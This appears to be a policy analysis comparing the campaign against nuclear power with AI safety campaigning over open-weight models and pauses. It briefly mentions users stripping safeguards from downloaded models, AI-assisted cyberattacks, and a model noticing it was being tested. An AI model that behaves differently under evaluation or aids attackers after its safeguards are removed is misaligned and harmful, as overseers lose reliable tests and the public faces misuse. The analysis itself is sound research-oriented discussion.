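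We can't tell from a handful of cases which of these things caused the changes. The obvious examples are organisations that changed their position, but to learn whether internal campaigns work, we would also have to count the campaigns that failed. Some of those failures were in the English and Welsh party's own earlier votes. Between those votes and the one in 2026, the party's membership grew rapidly, a new campaign group formed and younger members became more prominent, so we can't separate the effects by comparing the votes. Even knowing the vote count would help, since a narrow win would be consistent with newcomers having decided the result, while a landslide would mean that many longer-standing members had changed their minds.

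## How close is the parallel between anti-nuclear campaigning and AI safety campaigning?

AI safety campaigners want to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Some worry that people will use it to build weapons, others that humans will lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and the most worried think this could kill everyone. Until recently most of them worked quietly, inside AI companies or as advisers to governments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI then began protesting in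 the streets, and how a few activists went on hunger strike in 2025, one outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Their protests remain far smaller than the German marches against nuclear power in 2011.

Critics of AI safety campaigners use the campaign against nuclear power as a warning. Some people who want to slow AI down find it encouraging, because it seems to show that the public can refuse a technology.

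### Ngo's warning about useful research

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the comparison in 2023 during an online debate about pausing AI. He imagined two futures for the AI safety movement. In the first, its members know the latest models better than anyone, attract the most talented young researchers, and can supply competent officials when the public demands regulation. In the second, the movement becomes something like environmentalism, with more followers but fewer allies among people who understand the technology. Ngo said someone had already called a friend of his, a machine learning researcher, "worse than Hitler".

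Ngo argued that environmentalists often block some of the most valuable work on climate change, including nuclear power. Safety campaigners might likewise block work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One of his examples was interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Campaigners might unintentionally slow this research by putting up too many barriers to studying advanced models, out of fear that it would also make AI more capable or that someone would misuse it. That would be self-defeating in the strict sense, because alignment research is supposed to reduce the risk that campaigners worry about.

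Ngo admitted that he had caricatured both futures, and he thought public campaigns for strong rules could be valuable. He worked for a company that a pause by all laboratories would have restricted, and he added a note saying so after a reader asked him to. His evidence was thin, since he cited a complaint that interpretability had no rigorous basis and might help companies pass their products off as safe, but named no alignment project that campaigners had stopped.

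The climate movement offers a better example of what he feared. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a veteran climate campaigner recalls that activists long treated adaptation, or preparing for a warmer world, as surrender. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that believing we can adapt to almost anything was "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but adaptation remains underfunded. Activists neglected useful work because it seemed to weaken the case for their main demand.

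Several readers disagreed with Ngo. One argued that the comparison could equally favour a mass movement. A community of researchers might make too little progress, or attract talented people who then made AI more powerful, while a mass movement might win new laws and large sums for research, as environmentalists did for clean energy. Ngo answered that money would help alignment less than it had helped solar power, because progress in alignment is harder to measure and lack of funding is less of an obstacle. A former organiser of school climate strikes agreed with him that opposing nuclear power had been foolish, but thought that environmentalism had still done more good than harm. That is a fair reply to anyone who would dismiss a whole movement over one mistake, but such a mistake is still worth avoiding.

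Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, made the case for protest in reply to a different critic. He thought the existing path was riskier than a popular campaign, and he cited the abolitionists and the suffragettes as movements that had succeeded. He also thought that PauseAI's demand would be hard to distort because it was in the group's name, and that meeting it would require no big sacrifices. The claim about sacrifices is doubtful. *Notes from the other existential risk* predicts that the argument for restraint will be much harder to win for AI than for fossil fuels, because AI's benefits are so large.

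PauseAI's name could also be a liability, because the group would find it hard to stop asking for a pause. The Sierra Club, by contrast, could drop its opposition to reactors without changing its name. Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that movements commit themselves to specific demands and that members often see a change of demand as betrayal. He wrote in 2025 that if campaigners had organised around halting AI at GPT-4's level, their demand would already have been unworkable.

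### Stopping whatever can be stopped

Another online critic suggested that the anti-nuclear movement did harm because it could stop useful reactors but not weapons. Opponents get several chances to block a reactor because it needs a site, a licence and a great deal of borrowed money, while a weapons laboratory needs little more than a willing government. Somebody replied that the world's stock of nuclear warheads had fallen to about a sixth of its 1986 peak, though he thought the collapse of the Soviet Union contributed more to this than protest did.

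This argument transfers to AI more easily than Ngo's does. Campaigners can put pressure on a company that sells to the public, publishes its safety policies and has offices in London or San Francisco. They have much less influence over a secret military programme or a company in a country that doesn't allow protest. If the developers they can influence are also the more careful ones, a successful campaign could put a less careful developer in the lead. Still, campaigners can stop harmful projects too. The Sierra Club opposed nuclear power but also helped to defeat many proposed coal plants.

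Some AI protesters have tried to avoid the problem. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, one of their demands in 2026 was that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does too. A company that made this promise would not fall behind its rivals, because it would stop only when they did. But the article observes that such a hedged demand can attract only a limited number of people. A blunter slogan might draw a larger crowd, though it might also put all the pressure on the nearest company.

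Other campaigners prefer a precedent from nuclear weapons. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, writes that they have taken inspiration from the freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Rothman, a conservative journalist, is critical of the freeze and cites the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called it an idea of "unmatched strategic vacuity". Whether or not the freeze was wise, it resembles a pause by all AI developers more closely than a campaign against reactors does, because each superpower feared falling behind the other. An American utility that cancelled a reactor faced no such threat from French reactors.

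### Did oil companies create the fear of nuclear power?

The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared fear of AI to fear of nuclear power in a March 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He wrote that oil companies "worked for years to create fear of nuclear energy", and that this held reactors back and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. He thinks large AI companies are now exaggerating the dangers of AI to block free open-source competitors.

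Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but he objects to organisations that test which messages will turn the public against AI. Campaigners can choose a message for its effect and still be right about the danger. At Bodega Bay, Doris Sloan played on residents' emotions, and the reactor site did have an earthquake fault.

The letter's history is mostly wrong about oil. The usual evidence is a $200,000 gift that Robert O. Anderson, head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, supposedly made to David Brower in 1970 to start Friends of the Earth. Makarin and colleagues repeat the story in their study of Chernobyl, and the nuclear advocate Rod Adams (2013) makes it his main evidence against the oil industry in *Robert O. Anderson*. But the historians Cyrus Mody and Odinn Melsted told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that the story is a conspiracy theory. They found evidence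 only that Anderson pledged $10,000 to set up a separate organisation, the John Muir Institute, and gave it another $60,000 for Brower's salary and a conference.

The left-wing magazine *Ramparts* published the $200,000 figure as early as 1970, so later nuclear advocates did not invent it. Even if the figure is correct, Anderson got little for his money. Brower almost immediately began fighting an Alaskan oil pipeline in which Atlantic Richfield had a stake, and Anderson stopped donating. Drilled also reports that Brower did not oppose nuclear power at the time, though he already had doubts about its safety.

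Adams concedes that Anderson's obituary described him as favouring nuclear power, but replies that this is easy to say in public. Adams originally wrote that Anderson used the threat of cheap nuclear energy to pressure the Saudi king in 1956, but in *Smoking Gun Part 8*, blogging as Atomicrod, he accepts that the envoy was most likely a different man, Robert B. Anderson.

Jack Devanney, who supports nuclear power and worked in the oil business from the late 1970s, also rejects the story in *Big Oil and Nuclear Power*. Oil companies invested heavily in reactors and their fuel. Gulf Oil bought the reactor developer General Atomics in 1967, Shell became its partner in 1973, and Exxon set up a nuclear fuel business in 1969 that eventually lost a great deal of money. Oil supplied about a sixth of American electricity in the early 1970s, but the companies earned far more from transport fuels and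 chemicals.

Coal interests, by contrast, fought nuclear power from the start, according to Devanney, and the evidence on British miners' MPs supports him for the years after Chernobyl. Drilled goes too far in saying there is no good evidence that American fossil fuel producers tried to suppress nuclear power, because mining companies lobbied against federal support for it in the 1960s. Ng's claim of "millions" of deaths also requires generous assumptions. Lang's steady-growth scenario gives 1.7 to 4.2 million deaths if the missing reactors would have replaced coal, but public fear would have to explain most of the shortfall in reactors, and weak demand explains much of it.

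Anti-nuclear campaigners had their own reasons for opposing reactors, and coal interests found them useful. Oil companies did not invent the fear, so the lesson for AI is not simply to look for hidden sponsors. The two industries also talk about risk differently. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, points out that nuclear companies always played down the danger of their reactors, while AI executives advertise the danger of their products. AlgorithmWatch considers this a way to distract people from the harm AI is already doing, though some executives may simply be worried. Either way, AI campaigners can quote the industry in their support, which opponents of reactors could rarely do.

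### Nuclear power as proof that societies can refuse

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts case study on nuclear power, took almost the opposite lesson from the same history. He was looking for cases of what he called resisted technological temptations, in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A list of such cases would be evidence against the common claim that someone is bound to build AI if it is useful enough.

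The United States has made reactors so expensive that Heninger estimates large gains from better rules. If reactors built under such rules replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, they would save $20 per megawatt-hour, or $16 billion a year, and around 20,000 lives. Italy went further than the United States and gave up nuclear power altogether. Its voters rejected it in a 1987 referendum after Chernobyl, and by 1990 the country had shut all four of its reactors. In 2011, 94 per cent of voters rejected a later government's plan to build new ones.

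He concludes that technological development is not inevitable, and that small groups can block individual projects and build on those victories to form national movements. Politicians can also act decisively after a frightening accident, though not always sensibly. Activists have also noticed the effect of such accidents. Waging Nonviolence (2025) lists Chernobyl among the "trigger events" that help an existing movement grow, and discusses what AI safety campaigners would need.

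Heninger's encouragement and Ngo's warning both assume that opposition made a substantial difference. The pseudonymous writer transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) criticizes both, arguing in *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* that cheap gas and flat demand for electricity also held reactors back. American regulators licensed fourteen reactors during the revival that began in the 2000s, but companies built only two of them, with heavy support from government loans. A utility that turns down a reactor because it would lose money is not resisting a temptation to build it, and protesters deserve neither blame nor credit for its decision. Italy and Germany are better evidence for both the encouragement and the warning, because they gave up working reactors.

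Italians who voted against reactors could still get electricity from other sources, whereas a country that refused the most capable AI might have no equivalent substitute. Italy could also get much of what its voters wanted by acting alone, since closing its reactors removed the risk of an accident at home. One country's refusal achieves much less if the danger is an AI system that could harm people anywhere.

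### The five links applied to AI

The argument that opposing nuclear power was self-defeating had five steps, and AI has a version of each.

1. **Safety groups oppose some AI development.** PauseAI does. Many safety researchers work for AI companies and don't.
2. **Their opposition reduces it.** The 2023 letter did not bring about the six-month pause by all laboratories that it asked for.
3. **Something else fills the gap**, such as a model from a less careful developer.
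4. **The replacement makes a catastrophe more likely**, which is what the campaigners were trying to prevent.
5. **They keep their position after they could have known this.**

Critics of AI campaigners often skip the fourth step and talk about what the world would lose. Ng's concern for the "many people that would benefit from faster AI development" is about such losses. Suppose that every developer pauses for a year, new medicines arrive a year late, and 500,000 people die as a result, but the pause reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent. People could reasonably oppose the pause because of those deaths, but it isn't self-defeating, because it makes a catastrophe less likely. If it raised the chance to 11 per cent, it would be self-defeating even if no medicine arrived late.

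Whether AI safety campaigning defeats its own aim depends, as with environmental groups, on how broadly we describe that aim. A campaigner who wants to save as many lives as possible has to count the lives lost if slowing AI delays new medicines, but one who wants only to prevent human extinction does not. Slowing AI could still work against the narrower aim, because AI might have helped to prevent some other catastrophe, such as a pandemic.

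The third and fourth steps are much harder to check for AI than for nuclear power. Economists could estimate which German coal plants ran more after the reactors closed. Nobody has a similar record of what happens when an AI developer stops, and the likely replacement depends on whether a policy restricts open-weight models or pauses the largest training runs.

### Where the two cases differ

| | Nuclear power | Advanced AI | Does the nuclear warning apply? |
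|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Many deaths, mass evacuation | Possibly human extinction | Less to costs, more to backfire |
| Substitute | Coal and gas in the 1970s; now also wind and solar | Existing tools if everyone stops; a rival's model if one developer stops | More to a pause by one company or country than by all |
| Reversibility | Closed reactors seldom reopen | Developers can resume training; nobody can undo extinction | Less |
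| Builders | Companies in about 30 countries, with mostly local accident risk | A handful of leading companies, with risk that crosses borders | More if only some stop |
| Risk data | Decades of operation | No catastrophe to count | More |

The possibility of extinction makes it easier to defend a costly campaign. Jarvis and colleagues could compare the German phase-out with a Fukushima-sized accident and find that the phase-out cost more, but no similar calculation would settle the question for a danger that might kill everyone. That possibility also makes a mistake far worse. With about 8 billion people alive, a campaign that changes the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point changes the expected number of deaths by 8 million, up or down. That is more than Lang's highest estimate of the deaths that the unbuilt reactors in his steady-growth scenario would have prevented. Campaigners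 therefore have more reason both to act and to check what would replace whatever they stop.

Closing nuclear reactors did harm mainly because there was no safe substitute. People needed electricity every hour, so when a reactor closed, another power station had to run. Nobody needs a more capable AI model that urgently. If all developers stopped building them, people could keep using existing models, and the parallel with coal would largely fail. But if only one company stopped, its customers could move to a competitor, much as the German grid turned to coal plants.

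Reversibility mostly favours the AI campaigners, because a company that pauses training still has its computers and most of its staff, while a utility can't restart a reactor it has dismantled. Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima but didn't dismantle them all, so it has been able to restart some. But a temporary rule can last a long time. Illinois's conditional ban on new reactors dates from 1987, and the law that lifted the last of it took effect only in 2026.

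*Notes from the other existential risk* counts a handful of leading AI companies and "a dozen or two states that matter", and suggests that AI might therefore be easier to control than carbon emissions, which come from billions of people. Nuclear power also had few builders, so it differs less from AI in this respect. The more important difference is that a town could make itself safer by keeping a reactor away, but it can't protect itself from a dangerous AI system by refusing to host the company that trains it. The number of AI developers is also growing, and researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute quoted in the same essay, warn that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as more developers can build them.

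Today's AI campaigners resemble the Sierra Club's directors of 1974 more than those of 2024 because they have poor data on risk. The directors of 1974 had no death rates for nuclear power, and it took decades of reactor operation to show that they had overestimated its danger relative to coal. AI campaigners might be making a similar mistake, but they can't wait decades for data if the first catastrophe could leave no chance of recovery. Leicht contrasts them with road safety campaigners, who could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could count road deaths. Nobody can directly measure a change in the chance of extinction, so a campaign could raise the risk for years before anyone noticed.

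## Could campaigning against open-weight AI models raise the risks it is meant to lower?

Restricting open-weight models in one country could raise some of the risks that AI safety campaigners want to lower, but there is little sign that their campaigns have raised those risks so far. The United States, where many campaign groups are based, has never banned the release of such models, so the arguments that restrictions would backfire are mostly forecasts. They are convincing against a broad national ban, but much less so against testing the most capable models before release.

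### What a release allows

Anyone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it on their own computers, adapt it to a particular job and study its inner workings. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models, lists other attractions: users send no data to the developer, pay only for computing, and need not worry that the developer will change or withdraw the model.

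With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's interface, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban a user or repair a safeguard that someone has bypassed. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options permanently, because people can copy the files and run them where the developer can't monitor their use. If the developer discovers a month later that the model is good at designing viruses, it can take down the original download but not the copies.

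### What safety groups asked for

The earliest proposals were among the most restrictive. In 2023 the head of one small safety group called on the government to stop Meta releasing Llama 2, an open-weight model. The Center for AI Safety, a larger non-profit, proposed strict rules for any model trained with about 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly what OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020. Llama 2 took more than that, and critics argued that no developer could publish a model's weights and still comply. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, at first wanted a new agency to regulate models like Llama 2. It later proposed banning open release only for models that took more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations or scored over 85 per cent on a common test of knowledge. Those limits would still have kept open models below the level of GPT-4. Open models have since passed all these thresholds without a catastrophe,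 so they were probably too low.

By 2024 some groups were asking for rules that depended on how dangerous a model was. Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the US government to keep the weights of "high-risk" models from becoming widely available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the groups most pessimistic about AI, wanted developers to release weights only if they could be confident of causing no significant harm. MIRI (2024) thought existing models probably weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and saw their value to outside researchers as a reason for more openness. But it also said that nobody could yet establish that a model lacked a dangerous capability, and that users could add one after release. For more advanced models, its condition therefore amounted to a ban until the science improved, much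 as the Sierra Club's 1974 conditions did for reactors.

The Future of Life Institute proposed that courts presume developers of some advanced systems negligent unless the developers showed otherwise, and hold developers of the most capable systems liable regardless of fault. Such a law could discourage the release of open weights without mentioning them, because a developer might have to pay for what strangers did with modified copies. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) asked on the institute's behalf for export controls on a small category of dangerous models, with no exception for open ones. A government body would decide which models belonged in that category.

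The Center for AI Safety's political arm also co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for models that cost over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, wherever their developers were based.

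Some campaigners asked for rules that would have banned models already in use. But a ban on open-weight models is not the general position of AI safety groups, and the arguments that campaigning could backfire are much stronger against some of their proposals than others.

### How much do open models help attackers?

The case for restricting open-weight models starts with the fact that users can often remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. Developers haven't solved this problem, and they also can't see what users do with the model. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the only reliable safeguard may be not to publish it.

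In 2024 the usual view was that open models added little to what criminals could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) proposed judging them by marginal risk, the extra danger compared with closed models or existing tools such as web search. It found the evidence of extra danger weak for several kinds of misuse. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, used the same approach in a July 2024 report. The report recommended monitoring open weights rather than restricting them, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

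The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed out a problem with this method. If regulators compare each model only with the one before it, they may approve a long series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. For example, if each release makes a successful attack 5 per cent more likely than the last, 20 releases make it about 2.7 times as likely. The report proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first.

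In 2024 MIRI guessed that open models were about two years behind closed ones, but more recent tests have found a smaller gap in hacking ability. In mid-2026 UK AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before it. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. The open models were also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

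The gap may be wider for the newest closed models, whose hacking ability rose sharply in April 2026. In July, a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that another Chinese open model was well below them.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). By its account, attackers were using automated hacking software, originally designed for testing defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell illicit access to models. The software searched more thoroughly than people could, at little cost.

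This is much better evidence of harm than anyone had in 2024, but it doesn't show how many attacks open models caused. Suppose attackers used open models in 60 of every 100 such attacks, but would have gone to a reseller in 40 of those 60 if they had no open model to use. Open models would then have caused only 20 of the attacks. The Centre also said that the weaknesses were not new, the tools gave attackers no new capability, and good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

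Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations argued that openness lets many teams find and fix weaknesses. That may be true eventually, but the Centre's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Amodei is more worried about biology. He thinks a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a vaccine programme takes years. If he is right, giving defenders a head start of four to seven months would be useful against hackers but far too short against a virus.

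### Would restrictions hold back safety research?

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, because researchers need to look inside the model or change it. If a law kept all capable models closed, outside researchers would need permission from the companies whose products they were checking, and a company could turn away anyone likely to embarrass it. Richard Ngo warned about this kind of barrier to safety research. UK AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on open weights.

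MIRI answered that governments could fund limited access for researchers to the internals of powerful models without anyone publishing them. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, also looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. These arrangements could work, but only if governments fund them and companies can't choose which critics get access.

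How much research a restriction would prevent depends on its threshold. The 2023 proposals would have covered Llama 2, which outside researchers used heavily. A rule covering only the few most dangerous models would leave researchers with all the others, though some worrying behaviour appears first in the most capable systems. MIRI's example of a model noticing that it was being tested was Claude 3 Opus, a closed model.

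### Power in a few companies

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that restrictions would concentrate power. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people who want to do harm will train or steal models, so a ban would leave the technology to thieves and groups rich enough to build it. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) adds that rules on release hardly affect large closed developers, which sell access and rarely publish weights. It recommends regulating deployment, meaning the use of a model in products and services. That would spare open-source developers, but it would do little to stop a criminal from running a downloaded model in private.

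Some campaigners also care about concentration. Van Beek asked for export controls and strong antitrust enforcement in the same document, and said that consolidation increases the risk of losing power to an out-of-control AI. If the controls made the largest companies more dominant, they would work against one of his institute's aims.

Open weights weaken those companies' hold over customers, as the difference between 28 cents and $12.50 suggests, but they do less to spread power at the frontier. Training a leading open model still takes a lot of money, and a company or government can keep a stronger model to itself. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian state will do this, and open weights elsewhere might not prevent it.

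Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But not all closed developers support restricting open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed Nvidia's letter, leaving Anthropic the only leading developer that declined.

### Moving users to Chinese models

Most of the capable open models are already Chinese, and a ban on American ones would probably send many of their users to Chinese models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that this would make the world less safe because the United States would lose influence over the models that everyone else downloads.

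American companies use them too. In November 2026 a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another congressional committee found that Chinese open models were widespread in the American economy. The committees attributed this to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best, and found no competitive American alternative. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owned the coding tool Cursor, among the users.

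Critics can't fairly blame safety campaigners for most of this. Federal officials declined to restrict open weights in 2024, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so American companies were free to publish their best models. They mostly chose to sell access instead. Campaigners may have made some of them more cautious, but nobody has shown that this mattered more than the income from a closed model. Similarly, opponents of nuclear power wanted reactors cancelled, but in many cases the people who cancelled them had sufficient reasons of their own.

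The effect of a future ban would depend on which models it covered. The table uses UK AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability.

| Rule | What attackers could still download | Delay for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| American developers may not release models that only match Chinese ones | The best Chinese models | None |
| American companies may not use Chinese models | The best Chinese models | None |
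| American developers keep their most capable models closed | Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind | 4 to 7 months |
| All countries keep models above a set level of danger closed | Models below that level, and any released earlier | As long as the agreement holds |

The first two rules would burden businesses and researchers without obstructing attackers. Amodei makes this point about the second, arguing that people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The third rule does provide more time, even if China never joins, so the existence of Chinese models is a poor argument for publishing the most dangerous American ones.

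Switching to Chinese models would increase misuse only if they were more capable or had safeguards that were easier to remove. The House investigators warned of a different danger to ordinary users, which is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that normal tests miss. A campaigner worried about hidden flaws therefore has more reason to want good American open models than one worried only about terrorists, who can pick whichever model suits them.

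Some remedies avoid the problem. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet standards for safety and performance. Amodei would rather stop China from getting advanced chips. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) likewise argues that export controls have to be applied at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) reports that by October 2026 the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for allegedly training open models on the outputs of American ones.

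### Losing expert allies

People who build open models often have the skills that safety research needs. If they come to see safety campaigners as a threat to their work, they may refuse to help or dismiss sound warnings, as Ngo also feared. One participant in an online debate said they had liked AI safety when it was about making systems safe, but lost sympathy once it seemed to be about banning open models and opposing progress.

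More careful critics continued the discussion. In a letter on SB 1047, Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face supported the goal of responsible AI development but asked for changes to protect open-source developers. Campaigners could have avoided some of the hostility by not proposing thresholds that covered existing models, but they could not have avoided all of it. LawAI, a legal research group, observes that objections to such bills' vague wording and burdens on small developers easily become objections to any law at all.

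Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers the movement has lost this way. EleutherAI is a counterexample, because a year after signing the letter, its researchers worked with UK AISI on one of the most promising ways to make open models safer.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

That project was *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. Most safeguards train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the dangerous knowledge inside it. The researchers instead removed documents about dangerous biology before training. Compared with a model trained on the unfiltered data, the filtered models did much worse on tests of that subject and about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge for more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards.

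The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it. Filtering may also work less well against hacking, because a model that writes good software already has much of the relevant skill. An attacker could also choose an unfiltered model of similar ability, so filtering protects the public only if most leading developers adopt it.

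Even so, it weakens the assumption that releasing a capable model must mean releasing everything dangerous it could have learned. In 2024 MIRI said a related idea, building models that resist retraining for harmful tasks, was promising. MIRI said future versions of this approach could plausibly make models safe to release if the models lacked dangerous capabilities to begin with.

### Who has changed their mind?

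No prominent safety group seems to have reversed its view of open weights as openly as the Green Party reversed its nuclear policy, but several have narrowed their demands. The Center for AI Policy raised its threshold within months of its first proposal. The Center for AI Safety went from a threshold of 10²³ operations in 2023 to backing a bill that started at 10²⁶, a thousand times higher. Politics may explain these changes as well as evidence does, since a bill outlawing models that thousands of companies already used would have had little chance of passing. Whatever the reason, groups firmly committed to opposing open weights would have found it harder to narrow their demands this much.

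OpenAI, though a company and not a campaign group, offers a clearer case of evidence changing a decision. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It then kept its main language models closed until 2025, when it published open weights again. By then, Chinese competitors had given it a commercial reason to do so.

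Stanford University's HAI institute describes US officials moving away from an "innovation first" position in response to security risks. They began requiring advance notice of new models, and considered extending their scrutiny to Chinese open models as those caught up.

A good check for lock-in is whether people say what would change their minds. Amodei does, since he would let testing settle whether open models are riskier. MIRI named a line of research, but it also demands confidence that no existing test can provide, and it could easily keep making that demand forever. Nvidia and its co-signatories, on the other side, have a similar problem because they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for hacking, where companies can repair the damage and learn from it, but for a model that could help start a pandemic, it would mean adding protections only after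 a pandemic had happened.

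## Could campaigning for a pause in AI development backfire?

A campaign for a pause could backfire if it stops a careful company or country while others carry on. The arguments against a pause by all leading developers are weaker, though such a pause would be much harder to achieve. Nobody has tried one, so most of the evidence comes from economic models and the history of other technologies.

Critics set out most of the arguments in an online debate in 2023, a few months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at EleutherAI, gave a full version of them in *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023). She expected progress to jump when the pause ended, work to move to secret laboratories and less careful countries, and safety researchers to be stuck with old models. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the debate, also includes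 the worry that the companies most likely to obey a pause are those that care most about safety.

### One company: Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

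Anthropic held back one training run, but its researchers kept working on other improvements. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right. Anthropic might lose up to six weeks of its lead over competitors while delaying dangerous AI by only three days, which would be a very poor result if delay were the aim. But Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, and six weeks of work could help with those even if dangerous capabilities arrived on schedule.

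Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect, because the wait would recur with every model. If Anthropic kept this up, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

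Some critics think these steps are far too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström previously compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he likens Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h, whereas he wants the car to stop.

If only Anthropic stopped, other companies would continue the race. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic's safety practices spread to other companies through competition for staff and customers, and that this works best when Anthropic leads. The argument suits his company's commercial interests, but a campaigner who wants one company to stop still has to explain why its rivals would behave better afterwards.

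### One country: how long a lead lasts

If American developers paused and Chinese ones didn't, the Chinese could catch up, and how quickly they did so would depend on where their progress comes from. The economist Li Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader's methods. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up, not six. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

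In this example, a pause by one country lowers the risk almost as much as a pause by both. The chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if only the leader pauses for a year and continues its safety research, and 27 per cent if both pause. But Gan took the main inputs from an AI Futures Project scenario or assumed them, so these figures are not measurements of real risk. He also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If both countries pause for two years, the risk is 7 per cent with this assumption but 79 per cent without it, because in that case the follower, whose safety research is less productive, still builds its own dangerous systems.

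In Gan's example, some milder rules are self-defeating in the strict sense. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly cap on risk and a requirement that the leader's researchers use older models both lower the danger from the leader's AI but raise the danger to the world. Both rules slow the leader most towards the end of the race, when systems are highly capable and the follower can catch up. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would work similarly to the second rule but might be too short to have the same effect.

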